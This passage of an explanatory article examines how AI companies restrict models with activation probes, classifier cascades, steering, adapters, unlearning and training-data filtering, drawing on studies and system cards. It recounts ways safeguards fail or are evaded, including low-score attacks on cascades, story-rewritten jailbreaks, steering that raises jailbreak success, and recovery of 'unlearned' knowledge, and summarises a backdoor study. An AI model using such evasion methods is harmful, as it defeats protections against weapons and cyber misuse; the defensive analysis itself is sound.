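where $c_1$ is the cost of running the first check on all traffic, $c_2$ is what the second would cost on all traffic, and $p$ is the fraction that reaches it. Set $c_2$ to 1. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$. Most of that went on the first stage. With a probe, $c_1$ is practically zero and about 5.5% of exchanges go on to the second stage, so the total is $0 + 0.055 \times 1 = 0.055$. That is 8 times cheaper than the other cascade and 18 times cheaper than running the second classifier on everything.

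The rest of the 40-fold saving came from rebuilding the second-stage classifier on a newer model and making the surrounding software more efficient. The researchers credit the updated classifier with a threefold saving. Combined with the probe's 18-fold saving, that would give about 54-fold, so one of the rounded figures must be slightly too high. The costs in the table fit a factor of about 2.3 better than three. A company that already had an efficient classifier should expect a saving closer to 18-fold from adding such a probe, provided the probe escalates an equally small share of its traffic.

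The table also shows that the probe system refused slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe. The comparison is loose because the 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment" on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the other figures come from each system's first week in production. In a shadow deployment, a system usually scores real requests without acting on them.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers call this their strongest result. But at the other cascade's vulnerability rate, one would expect fewer than two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. Participants in the bounty program also found no such jailbreak for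 the other cascade, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an attacker who can reliably keep a cascade's first score low never has to get past the stronger classifier. The provider can make this harder by lowering the first threshold, but that raises $p$, and the compute required rises almost in proportion.

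### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, appeared in the same month and addresses long inputs. The researchers trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These probes cover only the input, while Anthropic's exchange probe also covers the answer.

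Cybersecurity is a hard subject for a filter because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The tests therefore included several kinds of harmless prompts:

- ordinary coding requests from users
- questions that only look like attacks, such as how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach
- conversations that stay on security without becoming malicious
- coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens

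The harmful prompts included short attacks, the same kind of attack buried in code, conversations that gradually turn malicious, attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The training data had about 3,200 examples, none of them long.

The researchers compared detectors by combining each one's error rates into a single weighted score. Flagging ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are rare. It counted 25 times as much as flagging a harmless security question.

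| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
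| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic above. An *attention probe* learns which tokens to give more weight in the average, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still outweighed the harmful ones. The researchers' *MultiMax* probe scores each token under several rules, takes the highest score under each rule, and adds those scores together. It detected the long attacks but also flagged many long harmless prompts. A version with twice as many rules flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

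The researchers selected a design that takes attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and then uses the highest average. It avoids most of both errors. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts reduced its weighted error to 2.38% but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs by trial and selection, to generate about 2,500 designs. The best one had a weighted error of 2.53%, which was not statistically significantly better than the selected probe's. AlphaEvolve had rediscovered MultiMax in an early version.

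The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a Gemini model to judge each prompt. In the paper's main results, both Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than the selected probe, although a caption describes the probes as performing better than language models. The order depends on the weights. Under an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks one-fifth as much, the selected probe had the lowest error at 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The uncertainty is also large, so it is fairer to describe the probes as about as good as the language models.

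Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At its best setting, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone and sent few prompts to Flash (8% in the main text, about 3% in an appendix). It reserves the more compute-intensive check for uncertain prompts, whereas Anthropic sends everything that looks suspicious to the next stage.

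Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Flash missed. The researchers counted a rewritten attack only if Gemini's answer to it was still harmful, which excluded stories that had made the request innocent. The test was also fairly mild, because the attacking model got only one attempt per request, while a real attacker can make as many as the provider allows. The researchers settled on one attempt after finding that ten attempts with feedback worked no better than ten fresh ones.

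They also report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and they credit a separate Google team with adding the probes to the product. They don't specify which design Google deployed, where it set the threshold, or what happens to a flagged prompt, so the error rates in the table may not match those of the deployed system.

### Unfamiliar text

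Real text can also differ from a probe's training data in ways other than length. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of prompts and found that their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned surface patterns rather than what makes a request harmful.

This seems hard to reconcile with the results of McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes did well on data quite unlike their training examples. The results may differ partly because the two studies measured different things. AUROC depends only on whether harmful texts score higher than harmless ones, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. If every score rises by the same amount on a new kind of text, AUROC doesn't change, but a threshold chosen on the old text may flag nearly everything.

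In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They set the threshold of a linear probe on Llama-2 to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, but the same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. They also found that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of a particular type. They recommend setting thresholds on traffic like that of the actual product, and reporting detection separately for each type of attack at a low false-positive rate. Anthropic's use of WildChat and live traffic follows the first recommendation, but its overall vulnerability rates wouldn't show whether its probes miss one type of attack.

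A single word can also cause a probe to misclassify a prompt. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". The probe could also err in the other direction, giving a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

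A false positive can mean that a biologist is flagged for using the normal vocabulary of the field. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), including several Anthropic co-authors, traced such errors to the way probes combine scores. The weighted loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* concentrates on the highest-scoring positions, so a few technical terms can decide the outcome. Their probe instead averaged the eight highest-scoring windows, and its training penalized uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

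The same study has some evidence that probes can detect more than vocabulary. The researchers tested models fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers, where the sensitive words no longer appear in the text. Probes trained on the original models still separated harmful from harmless exchanges, with an AUROC of up to 0.99.

He and colleagues argue that better training data would not have been enough, because Anthropic's data already included many harmless scientific conversations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a related problem, using probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email. A standard probe flagged a median of 80% of harmless conversations matched to the attacks, and 98% of another set of harmless look-alikes. When the training data included both kinds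 of harmless example, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. Changing only the classifier left most of the false alarms.

Both explanations can be right, since a probe can use a shortcut only if its training data allows it and its scoring method rewards it. The data fix reduced false alarms, but the probe also stopped fewer attacks. In applications missing from the training data, the standard probe stopped a median of 87% of otherwise successful attacks, while the one with fewer false alarms stopped 74%.

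## Can a company restrict a model by steering its activations or editing its weights?

Besides reading a model's activations with a probe, a provider can change them while the model runs, or change the model's weights. Anthropic named both approaches in its abandoned plan for a hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5. In experiments, mostly on open-weight models, some of these interventions made harmful answers much rarer. But they also changed other behavior unintentionally, and models that seemed to have lost dangerous knowledge often still had it.

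### Finding a direction

To steer a model, a provider needs a vector that stands for the behavior it wants to change. Researchers usually get one by subtraction. For refusal, they run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose again that a model has only three activations per token. If the harmful requests average $(3,\ 0,\ 1)$ and the harmless ones average $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$, then $v = (2,\ -1,\ 0)$. The third entry of $v$ is 0 because the third activation has the same average in both groups.

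The two groups should differ in the behavior and as little else as possible. If all the harmful requests were about chemistry and all the harmless ones about cooking, $v$ would represent chemistry as much as refusal. A widely used method called contrastive activation addition avoids this with pairs of multiple-choice prompts that are identical except for the final letter. The letter selects an answer that shows some trait in one prompt and the opposite answer in the other. Researchers subtract the activations within each pair and average the differences.

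While the model runs, the software replaces the activations at one or more layers with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the state $(1,\ 2,\ 0.5)$ becomes $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0.5)$. Later layers then process the changed numbers in the usual way. A negative $\alpha$ pushes in the opposite direction. The weights stay the same, so a provider can steer one request and leave the next alone.

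A direction can come from the model's own neurons instead of from labeled examples. Each *neuron* in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic study of open-weight models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that these vectors steer about as well as vectors from trained methods.

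Steering can also have a large effect in a commercial model. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would cause harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a single internal feature associated with refusal, and steering against it brought accuracy back up to 93%. They describe the work as preliminary. It suggests that one feature can largely determine whether a model withholds an answer it could give, but not that a provider could use the feature to withhold only one subject.

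Steering effects don't always grow in proportion to strength, although the formula might suggest that they do. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward their own task but together steered toward an unrelated third. Hewitt optimized the vectors to do this, so vectors from averaged examples may behave more predictably. However, Hewitt doubts that averages are any more natural, and notes that optimized vectors steer better. A provider should test the exact strength and combination of vectors it intends to use.

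### Steering only outside the normal range

If a provider steers all traffic, it changes harmless answers too. It can limit this by measuring the activations and changing them only when the measurement is outside a normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this method *activation capping*.

They wanted to keep models in their usual role as a helpful assistant, because many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who would comply. They listed 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, with five different role instructions for each. Three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, then answered 240 questions as each character. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) A judge model sorted the answers by how fully they were in character.

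The *Assistant Axis* is the model's average activation in its default role minus its average activation across the characters it fully played. The researchers also computed the direction along which the characters differed most, without using the default role, and it was roughly aligned with the axis. Bards and ghosts were at one end of this direction, and consultants and reviewers were at the other.

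The position of a state along the axis is the dot product $\langle h, v \rangle$, with $v$ scaled to length 1. Lu and colleagues used it to track models during simulated conversations. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

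Capping sets a minimum $\tau$ for this position:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the position is at or above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring the position up to $\tau$. For example, with $v = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $\tau = 2$, the state $(2,\ 2,\ 3)$ has position 2.8 and stays as it is. The state $(1,\ 1,\ 3)$ has position 1.4, which is 0.6 too low, so it becomes $(1.36,\ 1.48,\ 3)$, with position 2.

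The researchers tried several values of $\tau$ and several groups of layers. The best $\tau$ was the 25th percentile of 912,000 measured positions, which is close to the average position of ordinary assistant answers. Capping at this level probably changes quite a few ordinary tokens, but only slightly. Capping worked best when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The researchers tested the method on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful question. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of the prompts. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, the two models the paper reports capping results for. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence barely changed, and a few settings improved them slightly. When the researchers replayed the conversation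 about suicide with capping, Llama recognized the distress and suggested contacting other people.

At those starting rates, a 60% reduction would still leave between a quarter and a third of the attacks successful. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the best setting, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

Capping also acts on the character the model plays and doesn't remove knowledge from the model. Requests for technical explanations and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. The cap would therefore change little if a weapon-maker asked about a virus in the tone of a textbook, without role-play.

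The normal range also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 between two separate English runs, 0.91 between English and Spanish, and 0.38 between English and Swahili. The model's average default state was above the English threshold only in English. A cap calibrated on English would therefore move the default state in all 30 other languages, and furthest in those with little text on the web.

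Yoo and colleagues measured where these states lie, but did not test whether capping makes ordinary answers in Swahili worse. They did test plain steering on translated jailbreaks in nine languages, and steering toward the assistant end reduced the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. Steering away from it with a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English axis. The English axis may therefore be good enough for plain steering in other languages, but a capping threshold set in English could still trigger wrongly in all of them.

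Conditional methods can also target a subject. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When a condition is met, the method clamps selected features, holding them at fixed values. This reduced the model's ability to answer harmful questions while preserving its performance on harmless ones. The paper calls this unlearning, but the method removes nothing from the weights, and the restriction lasts only while the software applies the clamp.

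### Vectors that also change refusal

A developer might steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two such cases in *Steering Externalities*, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They built one vector to make the models refuse fewer ordinary requests, using harmless instructions paired with refusals and with compliant answers. A second vector made the models answer more often in JSON, a data format that software can process.

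As intended, the compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But both vectors also made the models less safe. On 400 plainly worded harmful requests, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, which has no obvious connection with safety, raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

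Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that succeeded 77% of the time against Llama-2 without steering succeeded 95% of the time with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but the researchers tried each on only 50 requests, so a rise from 10% to 14% means two more successes.

Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the first few words of the answer. A model that begins with "Sorry" usually refuses, and one that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket usually answers. The steered and unsteered models' predictions differed most at these opening tokens. They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones.

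The arithmetic of a linear probe shows how this can happen. If a model refuses when some score $w \cdot h$ is high enough, steering changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

so any vector that isn't at right angles to $w$ makes refusal more or less likely, whatever its purpose. A provider's own probe could shift in the same way if it reads activations that have been steered. The probe in the earlier example had $w = (0.8,\ 0.3,\ -0.4)$ and gave a token about altering a pathogen a logit of 1.3. With the vector above, $w \cdot v = 1.3$. Steering at $\alpha = -1.5$ would lower the logit to $-0.65$ and the score from 0.79 to 0.34, and the probe would miss the token at a threshold of 0.5. A company that uses both controls would need to recalibrate its probes on the steered model.

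Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this idea on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Their vectors were for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and none was designed to affect refusal. They combined the vectors with two simple jailbreaks, one that gives the model an opening sentence to repeat and one that forbids apologies and disclaimers. Depending on the vector, steering raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

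The average changes are much smaller than these extremes. The table shows the average change in the rate of harmful answers, in either direction, in percentage points across all traits and strengths.

| Model | No jailbreak | Required opening | Forbidden refusal phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
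| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues could largely predict the direction and size of the change from each vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction, computed by subtraction as above. Attacks became easier with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and harder with vectors that pointed along it. In every model except the smallest, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under the required-opening attack.

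But when the researchers removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in most models shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction therefore seems to be a good warning sign, but a developer cannot make the vector safe just by subtracting that component.

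These results also apply to steering a model toward refusal. One vector, built from statements opposing LGBTQ rights, happened to point along the refusal direction. It made jailbreaks less successful but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A company that restricts virology this way might make its model refuse harmless questions unrelated to viruses.

None of these experiments shows how large the side effects would be in a current frontier product. Within the Qwen family, larger models were more sensitive to a vector's similarity to refusal, but the average change under the required-opening attack peaked in the model with 14 billion weights. Lu and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion weights, and they note that none of their models was a frontier model or was trained to reason before answering. A frontier model with stronger refusal training might be easier or harder to disturb.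 A company can find out only by testing its own steered model, and Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

### Detecting a behavior is easier than switching it off

A company that already has a good probe might hope to steer with the probe's direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried something similar on 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Each model had a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Anthropic had earlier shown that a direction computed from a few simple questions could detect when such models were about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from six of these questions and steered along it to turn the backdoor off.

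The steering direction worked no better than random directions at switching off the backdoor. No single steering vector switched it off across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger.

A probe can detect a behavior using any direction that varies along with it, but steering requires a direction that the model uses to produce the behavior, and the two may differ. A probe's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that steering along the same direction would restrict the behavior. The study covered only small models and one kind of behavior, so it doesn't show that probe directions never work for steering.

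Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to written answers. A small disturbance at each token could add up over the hundreds of tokens in an essay, but choosing a letter takes only one token. This objection applies less to the capability results for activation capping because some of those tests, such as the one on instruction following, require written answers.

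### Adapters that a provider can switch on

Simple steering adds the same vector whatever the input is, while an adapter makes a change that depends on the input. The most common kind is a *low-rank adapter*. Take one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, which turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. The developer leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes

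$$W'x = (W + BA)\,x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The number 8 is the adapter's *rank*.

To restrict a subject this way, a provider could train $A$ and $B$ on examples of vague or incomplete answers about it. The servers would include the term $B(Ax)$ only for requests that a classifier flags. The same stored model would answer the student's essay question without the adapter and the weapon-maker's follow-up with it. Because $W$ is unchanged, the restriction would not apply to requests that the classifier misses.

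An adapter of rank 1 works much like steering. Suppose $A = (0.5,\ 0)$ and $B$ is the column $(-1,\ 1)$. For the input $(2,\ 1)$, $Ax$ is 1, so the adapter adds $(-1,\ 1)$ to the layer's output. For the input $(0,\ 1)$, $Ax$ is 0, so the adapter adds nothing. In effect, $B$ is a steering vector whose strength, $Ax$, depends on the input.

*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows this equivalence in a real edit. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by changing some of its weights. The edit did the same thing as steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. A company could therefore describe the same restriction as steering or as weight editing, depending on where in the software it makes the change.

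Adapters have side effects too. *Steering Awareness (2025)* trained a low-rank adapter on Qwen 2.5 32B to detect when someone was steering the model. The training had nothing to do with harmful requests and included ordinary instructions to help preserve the model's existing behavior, but compliance on 100 harmful requests still rose from 1% to 23%. Under the strongest steering toward compliance, the original model complied with 13% of the requests and the adapted model with 49%.

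The result comes from one model, and an adapter trained to withhold answers might not weaken refusals this way. Still, a provider that adds an adapter to restrict AI research, for example, should also retest whether the model still refuses requests about biological weapons.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

Steering and switchable adapters leave the original model in place. Unlearning is more ambitious, since it aims to change the weights so that the knowledge is no longer there for anyone. A simple version uses two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain, and trains the model to minimize

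$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

Each term is the ordinary next-token loss on one of the sets, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to predict the text to forget badly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this goal relative to predicting the rest well. If $\lambda$ is too high, the model also loses useful knowledge, and if it is too low, the model changes little.

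The formula rewards bad predictions, which a model can make without losing the underlying facts. Shone and Dunlap checked for this in publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

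The study also examined how knowledge stays hidden in the models. In some, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test produced models of this kind. In others, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. 新智元 reports that the models had around 460,000 neurons each. In a few of them, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought some of the right answers back to first place.

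A restriction that works like a trigger also hinders legitimate users. If text about cybersecurity is enough to disrupt the model, someone defending a network will set off the restriction as easily as an attacker will.

These tests required access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't have. But Microsoft researchers found that people can sometimes reach hidden knowledge through prompts. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting, yet revealed supposedly forgotten facts when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered such facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), though a typical attempt may recover much less.

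Further training can bring back even more. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. This suggests the knowledge was still in the models, since training on one set of facts should not otherwise have restored a different set.

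Unlearning may still be useful as one of several obstacles. Picking the right answer out of four is much easier than writing a usable plan for an attack, so a model can pass the probability test and still be less helpful to an attacker than it was before unlearning. But a low score on a multiple-choice test isn't good evidence that a capability is gone. Users can undo the safeguards in the weights of models that anyone can download, and Harabor and colleagues found more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals.

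### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning the material at all. Before training, they filter the collected text to remove documents about, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. These filters resemble the ones companies apply to prompts, but a mistake changes what the model learns instead of blocking a particular user.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch on what was left. On a test of such knowledge, the models' advantage over guessing fell by about a third, with no noticeable loss of general ability. The reduction was modest because a model can work out some of the removed information from the science that remains in the data.

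*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found stronger evidence of durability in models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training. Anyone retraining a filtered model has to teach it the material from the beginning, whereas unlearning has to find and disable knowledge spread through a finished model.

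The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This is less reassuring for virologists than for programmers and lawyers, because virology is closely related to the material that the filter removes. A filtered model can also still use information in its prompt, so one with a search tool might look up what it never learned.

Filtering also seems to work better for some subjects than others. A protocol for a particular pathogen may appear in relatively few documents, which a filter can find. Skill at cyberattacks draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers, and a developer can't remove all of that understanding without ruining the product.

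Training-data filters are also slower to correct, because the provider has to retrain the model, at least in part, whereas it can change a steering vector or switch off an adapter within a day. The provider also can't restore the missing knowledge for selected customers by changing a setting. If Anthropic had filtered the biology out of the training data for the weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share, it would need a second model for vetted biologists.

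## How do AI companies combine these controls?

Anthropic sells the same model weights as two products with different controls. Claude Fable 5 has been open to the public since June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was at first available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. Fable 5 is the best-documented example of how a company combines its controls, because Anthropic published a system card covering both products.

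For Fable 5, Anthropic kept the classifiers it already ran on all its recent frontier models to block content about chemical and biological weapons. It also added classifiers for four broader subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. These new classifiers usually trigger a fallback to a weaker model. A biologist's question about a virus might therefore go to the weaker model, while a request to make the virus deadlier should also trigger the older classifier and get no answer.

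### How Fable 5 screens for cyberattacks

Fable 5's cyber safeguard is a cascade like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens all traffic, a language-model classifier examines what the probe flags, and the decision to block depends on both results. The probe should flag a request for code that breaks into a shopping site, but not a request to fix a date error on the same site. Anthropic doesn't say how it weights the two results or where it sets the thresholds.

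Anthropic built the system's training data from a set of harmful cyber exchanges, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Over several rounds, it used automated attackers to generate new attacks and added them to the data. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

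A company can reuse the classifier on another model, but not the probe. When Anthropic let the public attack a similar system built around Claude Opus 4.8, it kept the classifier and trained a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations, using the same data.

Safeguards may not flag a long task until late. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had often done part of the work by then.

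### What the user gets after a flag

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes automatically to an Opus model, and the app tells the user which model answered. A user whose question about network security is flagged can therefore continue the conversation with a somewhat weaker model. Some other Claude interfaces also switch models automatically, and nobody can turn this off.

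The programming interface blocks the request by default and returns the reason. A developer can then write code that sends the request to another model, or opt in to having Anthropic's servers do it. This default suits a company that has tested its product on Fable 5 and doesn't want a different model answering unannounced. But as a result, the same question can get a full answer in the app and an error in someone else's product.

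How much a fallback protects depends on which model receives the request. In June, Anthropic planned to use the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic made it the fallback for biology but kept Opus 4.8 for cyber requests, probably because Opus 5 did much better on a test of turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4%, according to Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1. Sending hacking requests to Opus 5 would therefore have lost much of the benefit of withholding Fable's answer.

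The fallback model also has its own refusal training, and the older weapons classifiers run on it, so a harmful request that reaches Opus may still be refused or blocked.

### What Anthropic has changed since June

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design and mostly changed what the classifiers detect. Fable 5 was unavailable until July 1, when it returned with a new classifier aimed at a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

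Fable 5.1, released in September, lets anyone search source code for security flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable files that software companies ship. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule is imperfect, since an attacker can download open-source code and a defender may need to check a program they bought. But a classifier can apply it from the conversation alone, without knowing who is asking.

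Anthropic sorts cyber work into benign, high-risk dual-use and prohibited uses. Fable 5.1 blocks the last two for the general public. It also blocks some harmless work, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills. Its safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than those on Opus 5.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. It still blocks penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses), exploit writing and most biology research, but it blocks far fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The fallback models are still Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the new system card, notes that Fable and Mythos again differ only in their safeguards.

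Access to Mythos has since widened. Organizations can now apply through two programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, a product that runs on the model, scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. The product limits what customers can do with Mythos, because it offers one defensive use instead of an open prompt.

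### What other companies disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar cascade for biology. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model checks which category of biological risk the answer belongs to, and the company can block the answer and act against the account. The first stage is a separate classifier rather than a probe.

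Google's developer documentation for Gemini describes filters on both prompts and answers. Developers can adjust the thresholds for some categories, and a blocked request returns a reason. Google also runs the cyber misuse probes described earlier.

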